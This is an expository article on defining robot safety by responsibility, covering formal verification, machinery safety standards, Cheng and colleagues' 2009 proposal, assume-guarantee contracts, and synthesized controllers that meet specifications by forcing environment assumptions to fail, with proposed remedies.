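# Robot safety defined by responsibility: when an unsafe outcome is charged to the robot and when to its environment

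## What "safe" means in formal verification and in robotics

Some researchers call a robot safe if it is never responsible for a collision. This definition replaces a simpler one, that the robot never collides, which no robot among people can meet because a person can always walk into it. A rule written beforehand defines when the robot is responsible, and researchers have proposed several such rules for robot arms, mobile robots and self-driving cars.

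Defining robot safety by responsibility involves two fields that use the word "safe" differently. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and machines mathematically instead of testing them. Robotics takes its safety standards from the wider family of machinery standards. In a two-page abstract from 2009, *Toward the Design of Robotic Software with Verifiable Safety*, Cheng, Rickert and colleagues complained that safety has an exact meaning in verification while the roboticists' concept is "coarse". Their example was a person who hits a robot on purpose.

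### States, runs and bad states

A verifier, usually a program but sometimes a person, works on a model of the system. A state assigns one value to each variable in the model. A transition is a step the model allows from one state to another, and a run is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and follows transitions. Mitra (2026), in *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture course at the University of Illinois, starts with a traffic light that has three states and three transitions. Its run repeats green, yellow, red forever.

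Someone then marks certain states as bad. A state is reachable if some run arrives at it, and the system is safe if no bad state is reachable. If Reach is the set of reachable states and U is the set of bad ones, the safety property is Reach ∩ U = ∅, meaning that the two sets have no member in common. Testing cannot establish this in general, because each test follows only one run. A test may find a bad state, but a thousand runs without one do not rule out reaching a bad state in the next.

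Verification researchers separate safety from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the pair in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness. In their account, a run that violates a safety property, for example through a collision, does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. No finite beginning of a run can make a liveness property impossible to satisfy. "The robot eventually reaches its charging station" is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered for an hour may still get there. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification normally needs both. With only a safety property against driving into people, a robot could meet the specification by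 never moving, and it would deliver nothing.

The definition lets whoever writes the property count almost anything as bad, as long as it happens at a definite moment. For example, the bad event could be "the robot touches a person" or "the robot touches a person while moving".

### A corridor with five cells

In this example, a robot and a person share a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The robot starts in cell 1 and the person in cell 5. A state is a pair of numbers giving the robot's cell and then the person's, so the system starts in (1,5). Of the 25 states, the five in which both numbers are equal are bad. In every round the robot moves first and the person second. The robot is programmed to move one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise to stay put.

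If the person stands still, the verifier starts with (1,5) and repeatedly adds any state that can be reached in one more round, which gives (2,5), (3,5) and then (4,5). The robot then stops because the next cell is occupied, so no new states appear. None of these four states is bad, and no run can leave them, which proves that the robot is safe in this case.

Now the person can step one cell in either direction or stay. In the first round, the robot moves to cell 2 and the person moves to cell 4. In the second, the robot moves to cell 3, which is still empty, and the person then steps into it. The state is now (3,3), a collision.

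A collision is reachable whatever the robot does, even if it waits in cell 1 or retreats whenever the person comes closer. A person who keeps walking left reaches cell 1 after four steps. The robot cannot go further left, and it cannot get past the person without entering the person's cell, which counts as a collision. Most people would stop or step aside, but the model contains no probabilities, so the verdict is the same whether such a walk is common or extremely rare.

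### Why the verifier answers yes or no

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and computing exactly which ones are reachable may be infeasible. Verifiers then compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a series of moving boxes that always encloses the tip of a robot arm. A hand that never touches a box never touches the tip. The set must also account for every movement that the model allows for people and anything else outside the robot's control. If the set contains no bad state, the system is proved safe in every run. If it contains even one, however unlikely, the proof fails. Mitra points out that this failure may be a false alarm, because the bad state may be one that the verifier added. In the corridor with the motionless person, a verifier that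 lumped cells 4 and 5 into one block would put the robot and the person in the same block, so it could not rule out a collision even though none can happen.

A successful proof still concerns only the model. Mitra's main example is automatic emergency braking. A car follows another and brakes once the gap shrinks to a sensing distance d. If it starts at speed v and loses an amount a of speed in each time step, it brakes for at most v/a steps and covers at most v²/a while braking. If it starts more than d behind the car in front, and d is greater than v²/a, it never hits that car. The bound is conservative. A car that travels 20 metres per step and loses 5 with each step of braking stops within 30 metres in this model, but the proof requires d to be more than 80. Mitra lists what the model leaves out, including friction, sensing errors, the timing of the control loop and uncertainty about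 what the car in front will do. These omissions don't make the proof wrong, but they limit which real cars it applies to.

### Safety as tolerable risk

Roboticists, unlike researchers in formal verification, usually define safety in terms of risk. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review of standards and regulations, quotes an international guide for writers of standards, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard on machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the related terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exposes a person to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are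 taken.

Researchers have adopted this vocabulary. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, lists a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load as hazards. Each leads to a hazardous situation only when a person comes within reach of it, and to harm only if that person is injured.

A draft revision of the machinery standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), ties the tolerable level of risk to "the current values of society", with the law as a minimum, so nobody can calculate it from the machine alone. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, the draft failed a vote, and European trade unions object to the term "tolerable risk", saying that the EU's Machinery Regulation does not recognise it and refers to "residual risk" instead. The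 next draft, which appears in Germany as DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

For robots that share a workspace with people, engineers express risk in measurable quantities. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes two common techniques. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches, to prevent contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps the force of the impact.

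*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple form of separation monitoring. A laser scanner measures the distance d to the person, and the robot moves at s(d) times its normal speed. The factor s(d) is 0 inside an inner protective field, 1 beyond an outer warning field, and rises linearly between them. If the fields ended at 1 and 3 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was 2 metres away. The size of the inner field is partly an estimate. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the standard formulas for the protective distance take account of the system's reaction time and how fast operators move.

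A roboticist may call a force-limited arm safe if it brushes against a worker gently enough to stay within its limits, but a verifier whose bad state is "contact" must call the same arm unsafe. Conversely, a robot may pass every check on contact and still burn somebody with a hot gripper because the model doesn't include temperature.

Research on robot navigation often uses a third measure of safety, the number of collisions. *AVOCADO* (2024) presents a method for steering a robot among moving people and other robots that may or may not make room for it. It argues that the method avoids more collisions than earlier ones, based on simulations backed by experiments with real robots. A planner can have fewer collisions than its competitors and still collide occasionally.

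In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) applied both meanings to a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure the human eye. They first assessed risk by ranking hazards by likelihood and severity and modelling the chance that a person enters the danger zone unnoticed. They then set a reliability target for the protective system, on a scale where each level requires a tenfold lower probability that the system fails when needed. Their image classifier needed 70% accuracy and reached 94% in the laboratory.

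They then wrote five pass-or-fail requirements for the robot's safety controller. For instance, if the system detects an untrained person in the middle zone, the controller must switch off the lamp and stop the robot within two time units. The requirements apply only once a person is detected, so the controller can satisfy all five while someone the camera missed looks into the lamp. The verification establishes how the controller responds to a detection, but not how often the camera misses someone, which remains a matter of probability.

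### Why no robot among people can promise never to collide

Standards for industrial robots have the advantage of a restricted setting. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers workplaces that exclude the public, where the people present are working adults. Delivery robots on pavements and self-driving cars have no such restriction on who is near them.

In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) leaves aside broken brakes, software bugs and perception errors, and asks only whether a robot that reasons correctly could guarantee that no collision will ever happen. It could if it had a complete model of the future that reached far enough ahead, and if it decided in time, but a robot among people has no such model. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, had already called a guarantee that holds "whatever happens" impossible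 for a robot with a limited view of unknown surroundings.

If a robot allows for every place a person might go, the region it has to avoid grows with time. Somebody who walks at 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 15 metres after ten seconds, an area of about 700 square metres, and after a minute the area is about 2.5 hectares. Eventually the region covers everywhere the robot could be. Every state is then what Fraichard calls an inevitable collision state, one from which a collision follows no matter what the robot does, and a planner that requires a guarantee finds no path. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014), a survey of navigation methods, also concludes that without assumptions about how obstacles behave, nobody can guarantee that a workable path exists. Its extreme case is an obstacle that pursues the robot.

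A fast enough robot could perhaps keep dodging a single pursuer on a large open floor, since it can react to the pursuer instead of fixing its path in advance. It could not do this in a corridor or while working at a fixed spot. Stopping does not rule out a collision either, because people can walk into a stationary robot.

The alternative is to attach probabilities to people's movements. The planner can then find paths again, but it can only make collisions unlikely. In a later article in the magazine ERCIM News, Fraichard wrote that most, if not all, self-driving vehicles of the time worked this way. He would rather keep the guarantee, but limit it to some collisions.

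## A person deliberately hits a robot: two ways to describe the case

A guarantee that covers only some collisions needs a rule to identify them. Cheng and colleagues suggested one in their abstract for a computing conference in Seattle in July 2009. Their example is a robot arm that moves in a plane, on a fixed or moving base, and locates things by stereo vision. It has to fetch an object while avoiding moving obstacles. A person deliberately hits it, although the robot "has tried its best to perform avoidance".

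If "collision" is defined as a bad state, a verifier must classify this system as unsafe. Cheng and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. Either the environment is underspecified, meaning that its description doesn't state what the person may and may not do, or the collision is not the robot's responsibility. They make two suggestions, which they hope will give roboticists and verification researchers a common language. They suggest that designers should, where possible, describe the environment "using negations", by stating what will not happen. They also suggest basing safety on responsibility, so that either the robot or the environment is responsible for any unsafe outcome and verification guarantees only the robot's part.

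The proposal is a few sentences and two footnotes long, with no formal definitions, so much depends on how one fills in the details.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

If the environment is underspecified, no rule limits what the person may do, and the verifier reports the system unsafe. The fault is in the model, and we learn little about whether the robot's program is good. Nobody in the model is responsible for the collision, because there is no rule to break. We can say that the robot is not responsible only if the model includes a rule for the person and the person broke it.

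In the earlier corridor of five cells, a moving person could cause a collision in the second round. This version adds a rule that the person does not step into the robot's cell. The verifier starts with (1,5) and finds (2,4), (2,5), (3,4), (3,5) and (4,5). None of these six states is bad and no permitted step leads out of them, so the robot is safe. The robot's program is unchanged. If a real person now walks into the robot, the explanation is that the person broke a rule, whereas before it was that the model lacked one. Stating what will not happen, as suggested, therefore turns an underspecified environment into a case where the robot is not responsible.

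Negations suit this purpose because they leave everything possible except what the designer has ruled out. A positive list of the things people do near robots would have to be complete, since the verifier would treat anything missing from it as impossible.

A designer can still rule out too much of what the environment might do. Suppose the corridor robot always moved right, even when somebody stood in the way. Under the rule that the person stays out of the robot's cell, the verifier would find that the robot runs into people. Under the rule that nobody enters the corridor at all, the robot would pass. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes the same difficulty in hardware design. In one example, a device must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal. If the environment sends cancel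 at every step, no device can meet both requirements. Assuming that nobody ever cancels solves the problem, but a device built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal.

Machinery standards also exclude some human movements. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place light curtains and similar safeguards, calculates distances from how fast people walk and move their arms. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2010 edition does not cover running, jumping or falling. The calculation therefore leaves out both a worker who trips and falls towards a machine and an attacker who runs at it. If one treats the exclusion as a rule for the environment, both have broken it, though the worker did nothing wrong in the ordinary sense.

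### The two-centimetre rule

In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues give one sample rule: an object will not come within 2 cm of the end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm, "without being previously sensed by the sensor in 1ms". They add in a second footnote that if an object breaks this rule and hits the robot, the robot is not responsible, but "for any other hitting, it IS the robot's responsibility".

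The wording about the millisecond could mean that the sensor registers the object at least 1 millisecond before it comes within 2 cm, which gives the robot a minimum warning. It could also mean that the sensor has registered the object during the last millisecond, so that the robot's information is fresh. A slow camera that takes ten readings a second has only about a 1% chance of taking one in any given millisecond. Under the second interpretation, about 99 out of 100 people who reached towards the arm would therefore break the rule, however carefully they moved.

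On either interpretation, the robot may have very little time to react. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the speeds that ISO 13855 prescribes for calculating distances, which are 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. At 1.6 metres per second, a person crosses 2 cm in 12.5 milliseconds. Adding a minimum warning of 1 millisecond gives a total of 13.5 milliseconds. The sensor may well detect the person much earlier, but the rule doesn't guarantee this, and a verifier has to consider the worst case that the rule permits.

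Robot arms take longer than that to stop. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 milliseconds as the stopping time of a UR5, a common industrial arm, from medium speed, and allows another 80 milliseconds for the controller to react. In 150 milliseconds a walking person covers 24 cm, twelve times the distance in the rule, not counting the arm's own movement. A deliberate blow is faster still. In *Biomechanics of the lead straight punch of different level boxers*, elite boxers' punches landed at about 5.6 metres per second.

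| What approaches the arm | Speed | Time to cross 2 cm | Distance covered while the arm brakes (150 ms) | Distance covered while it reacts and brakes (230 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person | 1.6 m/s | 12.5 ms | 24 cm | 37 cm |
| Reaching hand | 2 m/s | 10 ms | 30 cm | 46 cm |
| Elite boxer's punch | 5.6 m/s | 3.6 ms | 84 cm | 129 cm |

If the sensor first registers a person at the 2 cm boundary and the person walks on at normal speed, the person has kept the rule. The two collide before the arm begins to brake. Under the second footnote the robot is responsible for this collision, though nothing in its program could have prevented it. A verifier would discover the problem when the proof failed, because a collision would be reachable even though the person obeyed the rule. The designer would then have to increase the distance, slow the arm down or find better brakes.

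Enlarging the distance requires assuming a maximum speed for people. Zhang and colleagues used a standard formula to calculate a separation distance of about 35 cm. The formula adds up the person's movement, the robot's movement and margins for measurement error. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, it has since moved into a binding annex of the 2025 robot standard. Because the workspace was small, Zhang and colleagues assumed that people's hands would approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. At 1.6 metres per second, the formula gives about 53 cm. If the assumed speed served as the rule for people, a hand moving at 1.2 metres per second would break the rule under the first assumption but not the second.

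Even a sufficient distance only ensures that the arm has stopped by the time the person reaches it. The rule could prevent contact altogether only if it also forbade the person to keep walking.

The sample rule gives a strange result for the case that Cheng and colleagues started from. Someone who walks up in full view of the cameras and punches the arm has kept the rule, because the sensors could detect them. The collision therefore counts as "any other hitting", and the robot is responsible even if it did everything it could to move away. The robot is cleared only if its sensors could not detect the blow. The rule does not cover the person's speed or intention. Adding a speed limit would make the person responsible for the punch, but not for slowly and deliberately pressing a hand against an arm that has no room to retreat.

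The rule also depends on the robot's own sensors. Suppose a camera lens is dirty and a person approaches at an ordinary pace. The person comes within 2 cm without being sensed, which breaks the rule, so the robot's own defect relieves it of responsibility. A rule about people alone, such as a maximum speed, would rightly leave the robot responsible for detecting them.

### Rules kept and broken on each side

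Cheng and colleagues' claim that either the robot or the environment is responsible would be easy to accept if exactly one side broke a rule in every collision. With a rule for each side there are four combinations. The abstract has a rule for the object but none for the robot, apart from avoiding the collisions it would be responsible for. So suppose that the arm must begin to brake as soon as its sensor registers an object. If a collision happens, the two footnotes lead to these answers:

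| Object's rule | Robot's rule | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The robot, since this is "any other hitting" |
| Kept | Broken | The robot |
| Broken | Kept | The environment |
| Broken | Broken | Undecided |

When only one side has broken its rule, that side is responsible. When both have kept their rules, the robot is responsible. A correct proof would rule out such a collision within the model, so if one happens, the rules were probably chosen badly, as with the arm that brakes on time but needs 150 milliseconds to stop. Making the robot responsible by default seems reasonable because its designer can change the distance or the speed, while the person who obeyed the rule can do nothing more.

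The case is harder when both sides break their rules. Suppose a hand comes in slowly from behind a pillar, where the camera can't see it, and stops 1 cm from the gripper, which breaks the 2 cm rule. The camera then registers the hand, but the software ignores the signal and the gripper moves the last centimetre. Under the footnote, the robot is not responsible when the object "violates its rule and hits the robot". Here the robot hit the object, so the case could equally well count as "any other hitting". Cheng and colleagues had in mind a robot that had tried its best, and they don't discuss one that hadn't.

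A proof doesn't settle the matter either. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that a system built to meet its guarantee whenever an assumption holds gives no guarantee on runs that violate the assumption. Once the hand has entered without being sensed, the robot satisfies the specification whether it stops or carries on, though most people would still want it to stop.

Other researchers do not assume that every collision has exactly one responsible party. *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014) sketches one collision for which both parties are to blame and another for which neither is.

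"The environment" is also an odd thing to hold responsible, because it isn't a single party. It may contain several people, other machines and objects that nobody controls. In Cheng and colleagues' illustration, the moving obstacle is a stone. Holding the environment responsible for a collision with the stone can only mean that the stone moved in a way the model had ruled out. The label shows where the robot's guarantee ends, but it doesn't identify anyone who should have acted differently.

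### The controller and its tests

The rest of the abstract describes a controller that a verifier could check. While obstacles are far away, the robot plans its movements as usual, with continuous positions. When one comes close, the robot switches to a safe mode that divides space into boxes and time into steps. In the illustration, the arm is in box 1 and senses the stone in box 6. It predicts that the stone will pass through boxes 7 and 8, and plans to move through boxes 2, 3 and 4 at the next three time steps. Another component then smooths the path while keeping the arm in the right box at each time step.

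Cheng and colleagues say that this guarantees safety only partially, since other components must also work correctly and on time. The example also requires the stone to go where the robot predicts, which a stone might do but a person who wants to hit the arm would not.

*Applied Verification* (Cheng, Fristoe and Lee, 2008) describes a first test with an iRobot Create, a small round robot on wheels, which had to climb a slope without falling off the sides. Under what the paper calls a contract with the environment, the robot turns on the spot or drives straight ahead in 1 cm steps (1 cm along each axis on a diagonal), always faces one of eight directions, and has sensors that warn it when an edge is near. The steps are short enough that a warning always arrives before the robot can go over the edge. A program checked a model of the controller and the slope together and confirmed that every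 run reaches the top. The researchers then generated the robot's software from the verified model, adding code to translate raw sensor readings into the few values that the model accepts.

The 2009 abstract reports that the controller is guaranteed to climb the hill without falling off. The robot had no smoothing component, and the environment was static, with no person, moving obstacle or anything else that could break a rule by acting. The test therefore didn't address the division of responsibility. It also isn't obvious how to apply that division to this robot. If the wheels slipped and the robot slid over the edge, it would have moved further than the contract allows, and one could blame either the wheels or the slope. Cheng and colleagues list the modelling of changing environments among their unsolved problems, and their suggestion to describe the environment by negations depends on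 such modelling.

Cheng, Knoll and colleagues came closer later that year in *Examining Robotic Systems with Shape-Adjustable Manipulators under Dynamic Environments*, where they checked a simulated arm with three joints against a moving obstacle. The obstacle could move in eight directions or stay still, but it could not reverse direction from one time step to the next or leave a fixed area. These limits are negations of the kind the abstract recommends. The arm moved its end-effector away whenever the obstacle came within a set distance.

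The check took a lot of time and memory even in two dimensions. When the model recorded the arm's position on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the program used more than 2 gigabytes of memory and produced no result. A grid of 10 by 10 took 93 seconds. Recording only the corner points of the arm and the obstacle took 78 seconds and about a quarter of the memory.

The verifier tries every permitted movement, so it covers an obstacle that pursues the arm, as long as the obstacle keeps to the speed limit and doesn't double back. It doesn't cover a sudden blow. In the accompanying simulation, a user could act as the attacker by steering the obstacle by hand, but the paper gives results only for the verification.

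## Safety that holds only if the environment keeps its side

The proof about the simulated arm depends on limits to how the obstacle may move. Safety proofs for robots among people usually have the form "if the environment satisfies A, the robot satisfies G", where the assumption A limits what the environment may do and G is the guarantee. A deliberate strike violates A. How the designer has defined the "if" then determines what the robot must still guarantee to the person who struck it, if anything.

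### What a strike does to the proof

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a scheme that separates what people want from what a machine can do. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) places requirements in the environment, outside the machine. A specification describes only the machine's behaviour, in enough detail that a programmer can build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain knowledge, meaning facts that hold whatever machine one builds, connects the specification to the requirement. The designer has to show that K, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R follows logically from the domain knowledge K and the specification S together. According to Zave, the scheme makes it possible to determine exactly when the work on requirements is complete.

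For the robot and the person in the corridor of five cells, the three parts are:

- R: the robot and the person never occupy the same cell.
- S: the robot moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise stays put.
- K: the person never steps into the robot's cell.

No programmer can implement R directly, because R also depends on where the person goes. The programmer implements S, and the verifier's search through six collision-free states shows that R follows from S and K. If a person walks into the robot, R and K are false but S is still true. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when K and S are both true, so it gives no reason to expect R in this case.

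Cheng and colleagues' claim that either the robot or the environment is responsible rests on the contrapositive of the same entailment. If R has failed, K and S cannot both have been true, so at least one side broke its rule. K deserves some suspicion, though. It may be more or less a fact, such as a limit on how fast people can run, or closer to a hope, such as "nobody will step into the robot's cell", and the proof works the same way in both cases.

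Engineers use a similar idea to divide work between companies. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, developed a theory for industries such as aircraft and car making, where many suppliers contribute parts and everyone needs to know who is responsible for what. A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of runs in which the environment uses the part as agreed, and G is the set of runs in which the part behaves as promised. If M is the set of runs that the part allows, it satisfies the contract when

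M ∩ A ⊆ G

so that every run within the assumption is also within the guarantee. The most permissive part that satisfies the contract has the runs G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every run in which the environment breaks the assumption. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still defines a valid implementation in this way, as one that satisfies "A implies G".

A run in which a person deliberately strikes the robot violates the assumption A, so the check excludes it. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines a contract's environments as only those that meet its assumption, which rules out a person who hits the robot. The contract therefore guarantees nothing about what the robot does in such a run.

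### Why a plain implication is too weak

The set G ∪ ¬A is very permissive. It contains every run in which somebody hits the robot, even those in which the robot then swings its arm at full speed through a group of bystanders. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification.

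This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper is about reactive synthesis, in which a program automatically constructs a controller from A and G. If the program is also designed to keep the controller's circuit small, it may leave out any sensible response to situations outside A.

A plain implication also does not take the order of events into account, because it applies to the run as a whole. Suppose a robot drives into somebody in round 3, and in round 50 a different person hits the robot. The second collision makes A false of the run, so "A implies G" is true and the robot's own collision counts as permitted. *Composing Specifications*, an earlier paper by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, used the plain implication. Their *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) replaced it with a stricter condition, that G must hold at least one step longer than A does. For every number n, if A holds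 for the first n states of the run, G must hold for the first n + 1. The implication must also still be true of the whole run. The robot in the example now fails, because A still held when it drove into somebody in round 3.

Abadi and Lamport thought this change would not affect which systems anyone can build. A robot could exploit the looser form only if it knew in advance that somebody would hit it, and a system that doesn't control its environment cannot know that. They preferred the stricter form because it simplifies proofs about several components. Their argument is sound for a robot that cannot influence whether someone hits it, but not for one that can provoke someone into doing so.

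Applying the stricter condition to a strike also requires defining G carefully. In the corridor example, if each single move counts as a new state, one possible run is (1,5), (2,5), (2,4), (3,4), (3,3), where the person steps into the robot's cell in the fifth state. A held for four states, so G has to hold for five. If G is "the robot and the person never share a cell", it fails in the fifth state, and the robot has broken its specification even though the person made the move. If G is "the robot never moves into an occupied cell", the robot has met its specification.

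Abadi and Lamport expect that only a component's own steps can violate its guarantee, so no single step violates both the guarantee and the assumption about the environment. A guarantee of "no contact" can't meet this condition, because a blow from the environment that violates the assumption also violates the guarantee. The designer has to guarantee something about the robot's own movements instead.

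The condition is useful when two robots share the corridor and each guarantees to stay out of the other's cell as long as the other does the same. Although each guarantee depends on the other, together they keep both robots out of each other's cells, because the first robot to intrude would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. The same argument fails for liveness, because there is no first violation. If two robots meet at a doorway and each promises to go through eventually provided that the other does, both may wait forever without either breaking its promise at any particular moment.

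None of this protects the person who struck the robot. In the corridor run, the robot has no obligations from the sixth state on.

### Robots that make people break the rules

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares the problem to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes of a match that is going badly. Similarly, a controller whose actions influence whether the assumption A holds can satisfy its specification by making A false.

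With a small change to the corridor, the robot does this to a person. Cell 1 now has the only exit, cell 5 is a dead end, and the robot can pull into a bay beside cell 2. The person is in cell 5, and the robot, a cleaner, is in cell 2. Its guarantee is that it never moves into an occupied cell and eventually cleans cell 5. The assumption is that the person never pushes into the robot's cell and eventually leaves through cell 1.

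A sensible robot pulls into the bay, waits for the person to walk out and then cleans cell 5. Another robot drives up to cell 4 and never moves again. The person can then stay in the dead end forever, which breaks the assumption that they leave, or push past the robot, which breaks the assumption that they don't push. Either way, A is false, so "A implies G" is true even though cell 5 stays dirty.

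Requiring G to hold one step longer than A doesn't exclude this robot. It never moved into an occupied cell, and because "eventually cleans cell 5" has no deadline, the robot can't violate it before the person loses patience. If the person pushes, a rule based only on the push will classify it as a deliberate strike by the person, for which the robot is not responsible.

Synthesis programs do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tried a tool called slugs on a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls block movement between rows except in the middle column. The robot had to visit the upper left and lower right corners repeatedly, on the assumption that a moving obstacle, in effect another robot, would do the same with the other two corners. Both can easily do this if each waits for the other to clear the middle.

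With the controller that slugs produced, the robot waited until the obstacle had moved up, then moved into the lower left corner and stayed there forever. The obstacle could no longer reach a corner it needed to reach, so the assumption about it failed, and the robot therefore met its specification. If the obstacle didn't set off at once, the robot parked in the middle passage instead. In both cases, the robot also stopped making its own rounds.

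### How to rule out provocation

One remedy is to test the assumption before building anything. Chatterjee and colleagues require an assumption to be realizable for the environment, meaning that the environment must have some way to satisfy it whatever the system does. The assumption about the cleaning robot fails this test, and so is unsafe to use, because a person shut in by a robot in cell 4 has no permitted way out.

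They also compute assumptions automatically, by treating the specification as a game between the system and its environment. The program finds all the states from which the two could still succeed if they cooperated, then forbids exactly those environment moves that leave this set. In the original corridor, a cooperating robot and person could avoid each other from any collision-free state, so the only forbidden moves are the person's steps into the robot's cell. This is the rule added by hand in the earlier example. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this set of forbidden moves is the smallest one that suffices without also restricting the system, that the environment can always avoid these moves, and that a program can find the set in polynomial time.

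Assumptions about what the environment eventually does are harder to minimize. Finding the smallest set of them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large models. Chatterjee and colleagues instead find a set from which nothing can be removed. They assume that if the environment infinitely often gets the opportunity to make a certain move, it makes that move infinitely often. This conditional form suits the cleaning robot, because one can replace "the person eventually leaves" with "the person eventually leaves if the way out is clear often enough and for long enough". If the robot blocks the way forever, the person can now stay in cell 5 without breaking the assumption. The robot therefore has to clean cell 5, and it fails because it never does.

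*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* calls a test of this kind rather strong. Under it, a designer could never assume that people leave, however ordinary that assumption is, because any robot in a narrow corridor could block their way.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore put the restriction on the robot. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, at every moment, the environment still has some way of continuing that satisfies its liveness assumptions. Let L be the set of infinite runs that are possible when the robot follows its strategy, let A be the runs that satisfy those assumptions, and let pfx stand for the set of all finite beginnings of runs. The condition is

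pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

so anything that can happen in the short run must be the beginning of some run in which the environment does its part. The robot that stops in cell 4 for good violates this as soon as it arrives, whereas the one in the bay satisfies it.

A single run is not enough to establish whether a robot meets this condition. Suppose the robot waits in cell 3 while the person sits in cell 5. If the person stepped forward into cell 4, one version of the robot would back into the bay and another would stay where it was. As long as the person sits still, the two versions produce the same run, though only the second is blocking the way. So the condition cannot be another clause in G, and the synthesis program has to consider what the robot would do in all the cases that don't happen.

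Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm needs only modest extra computation. Its running time grows with the square of the size of the model, as the ordinary method's does. It handles GR(1) specifications, a widely used class in which the robot and its environment must each obey certain safety rules and do certain things infinitely often. In the maze, it produced the strategy in which the robot waits its turn.

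Non-conflicting behaviour can still be quite unpleasant. A cleaning robot that blocked the corridor for 59 minutes of every hour would count as non-conflicting, because the person could always leave during the next free minute. The maze model also rules out pushing, since neither party can move into an occupied cell, but a real person who has waited for 40 minutes may well push.

Another approach is to rank the possible outcomes. A plain implication forbids one combination and treats the other three as equally good. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* contrasts this ranking with two others. In the table, higher numbers mean better outcomes, and only the order within a column matters.

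| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept, G kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A broken, G kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A broken, G broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A kept, G broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The robot that corners a person and never cleans cell 5 belongs in the third row. A plain implication gives it the top rating. The error-resilient ranking ranks robots higher if they do their job even after a violation, but it still places the cornering robot above one that lets the person leave and then fails to clean. Only the cooperative ranking reverses this order and puts the cornering robot last.

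The paper sets four goals for a controller: to satisfy G whenever A holds, to do as well as possible when A fails, to keep trying when success isn't certain, and to help the environment satisfy A. None of the eleven approaches it compares meets all four.

### What the robot still owes after a violation

A designer can write a second contract for when the first one's assumption fails. Benveniste and colleagues' running example is a control unit with a monitoring unit that blocks certain wrong outputs. The contract for normal operation assumes that the control unit works, and the contract for exceptions assumes only that the monitoring unit works. Together they require only that the two units don't fail at the same time, and each contract's promise holds as long as its own assumption does.

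For a robot arm, the normal contract could be that the arm stops before anyone touches it, provided that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. The fallback could be that the arm stops within 230 milliseconds of any contact, provided that its brakes and contact sensors work. (Zhang and colleagues allowed their arm this long to react and brake.) A punch breaks the normal contract's assumption about speed, but the fallback has no condition on how people behave, so it still applies. If the arm keeps swinging for two seconds, it has violated the fallback, and the robot is responsible for whatever it hits in that time.

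A fallback also settles the case left undecided in Cheng and colleagues' footnotes, in which an unseen hand stops 1 cm from the gripper and the gripper then closes the gap. Suppose the fallback is that the gripper never moves towards an object its camera currently registers. The robot is then responsible for the gripper's movement over the last centimetre, however the hand got there.

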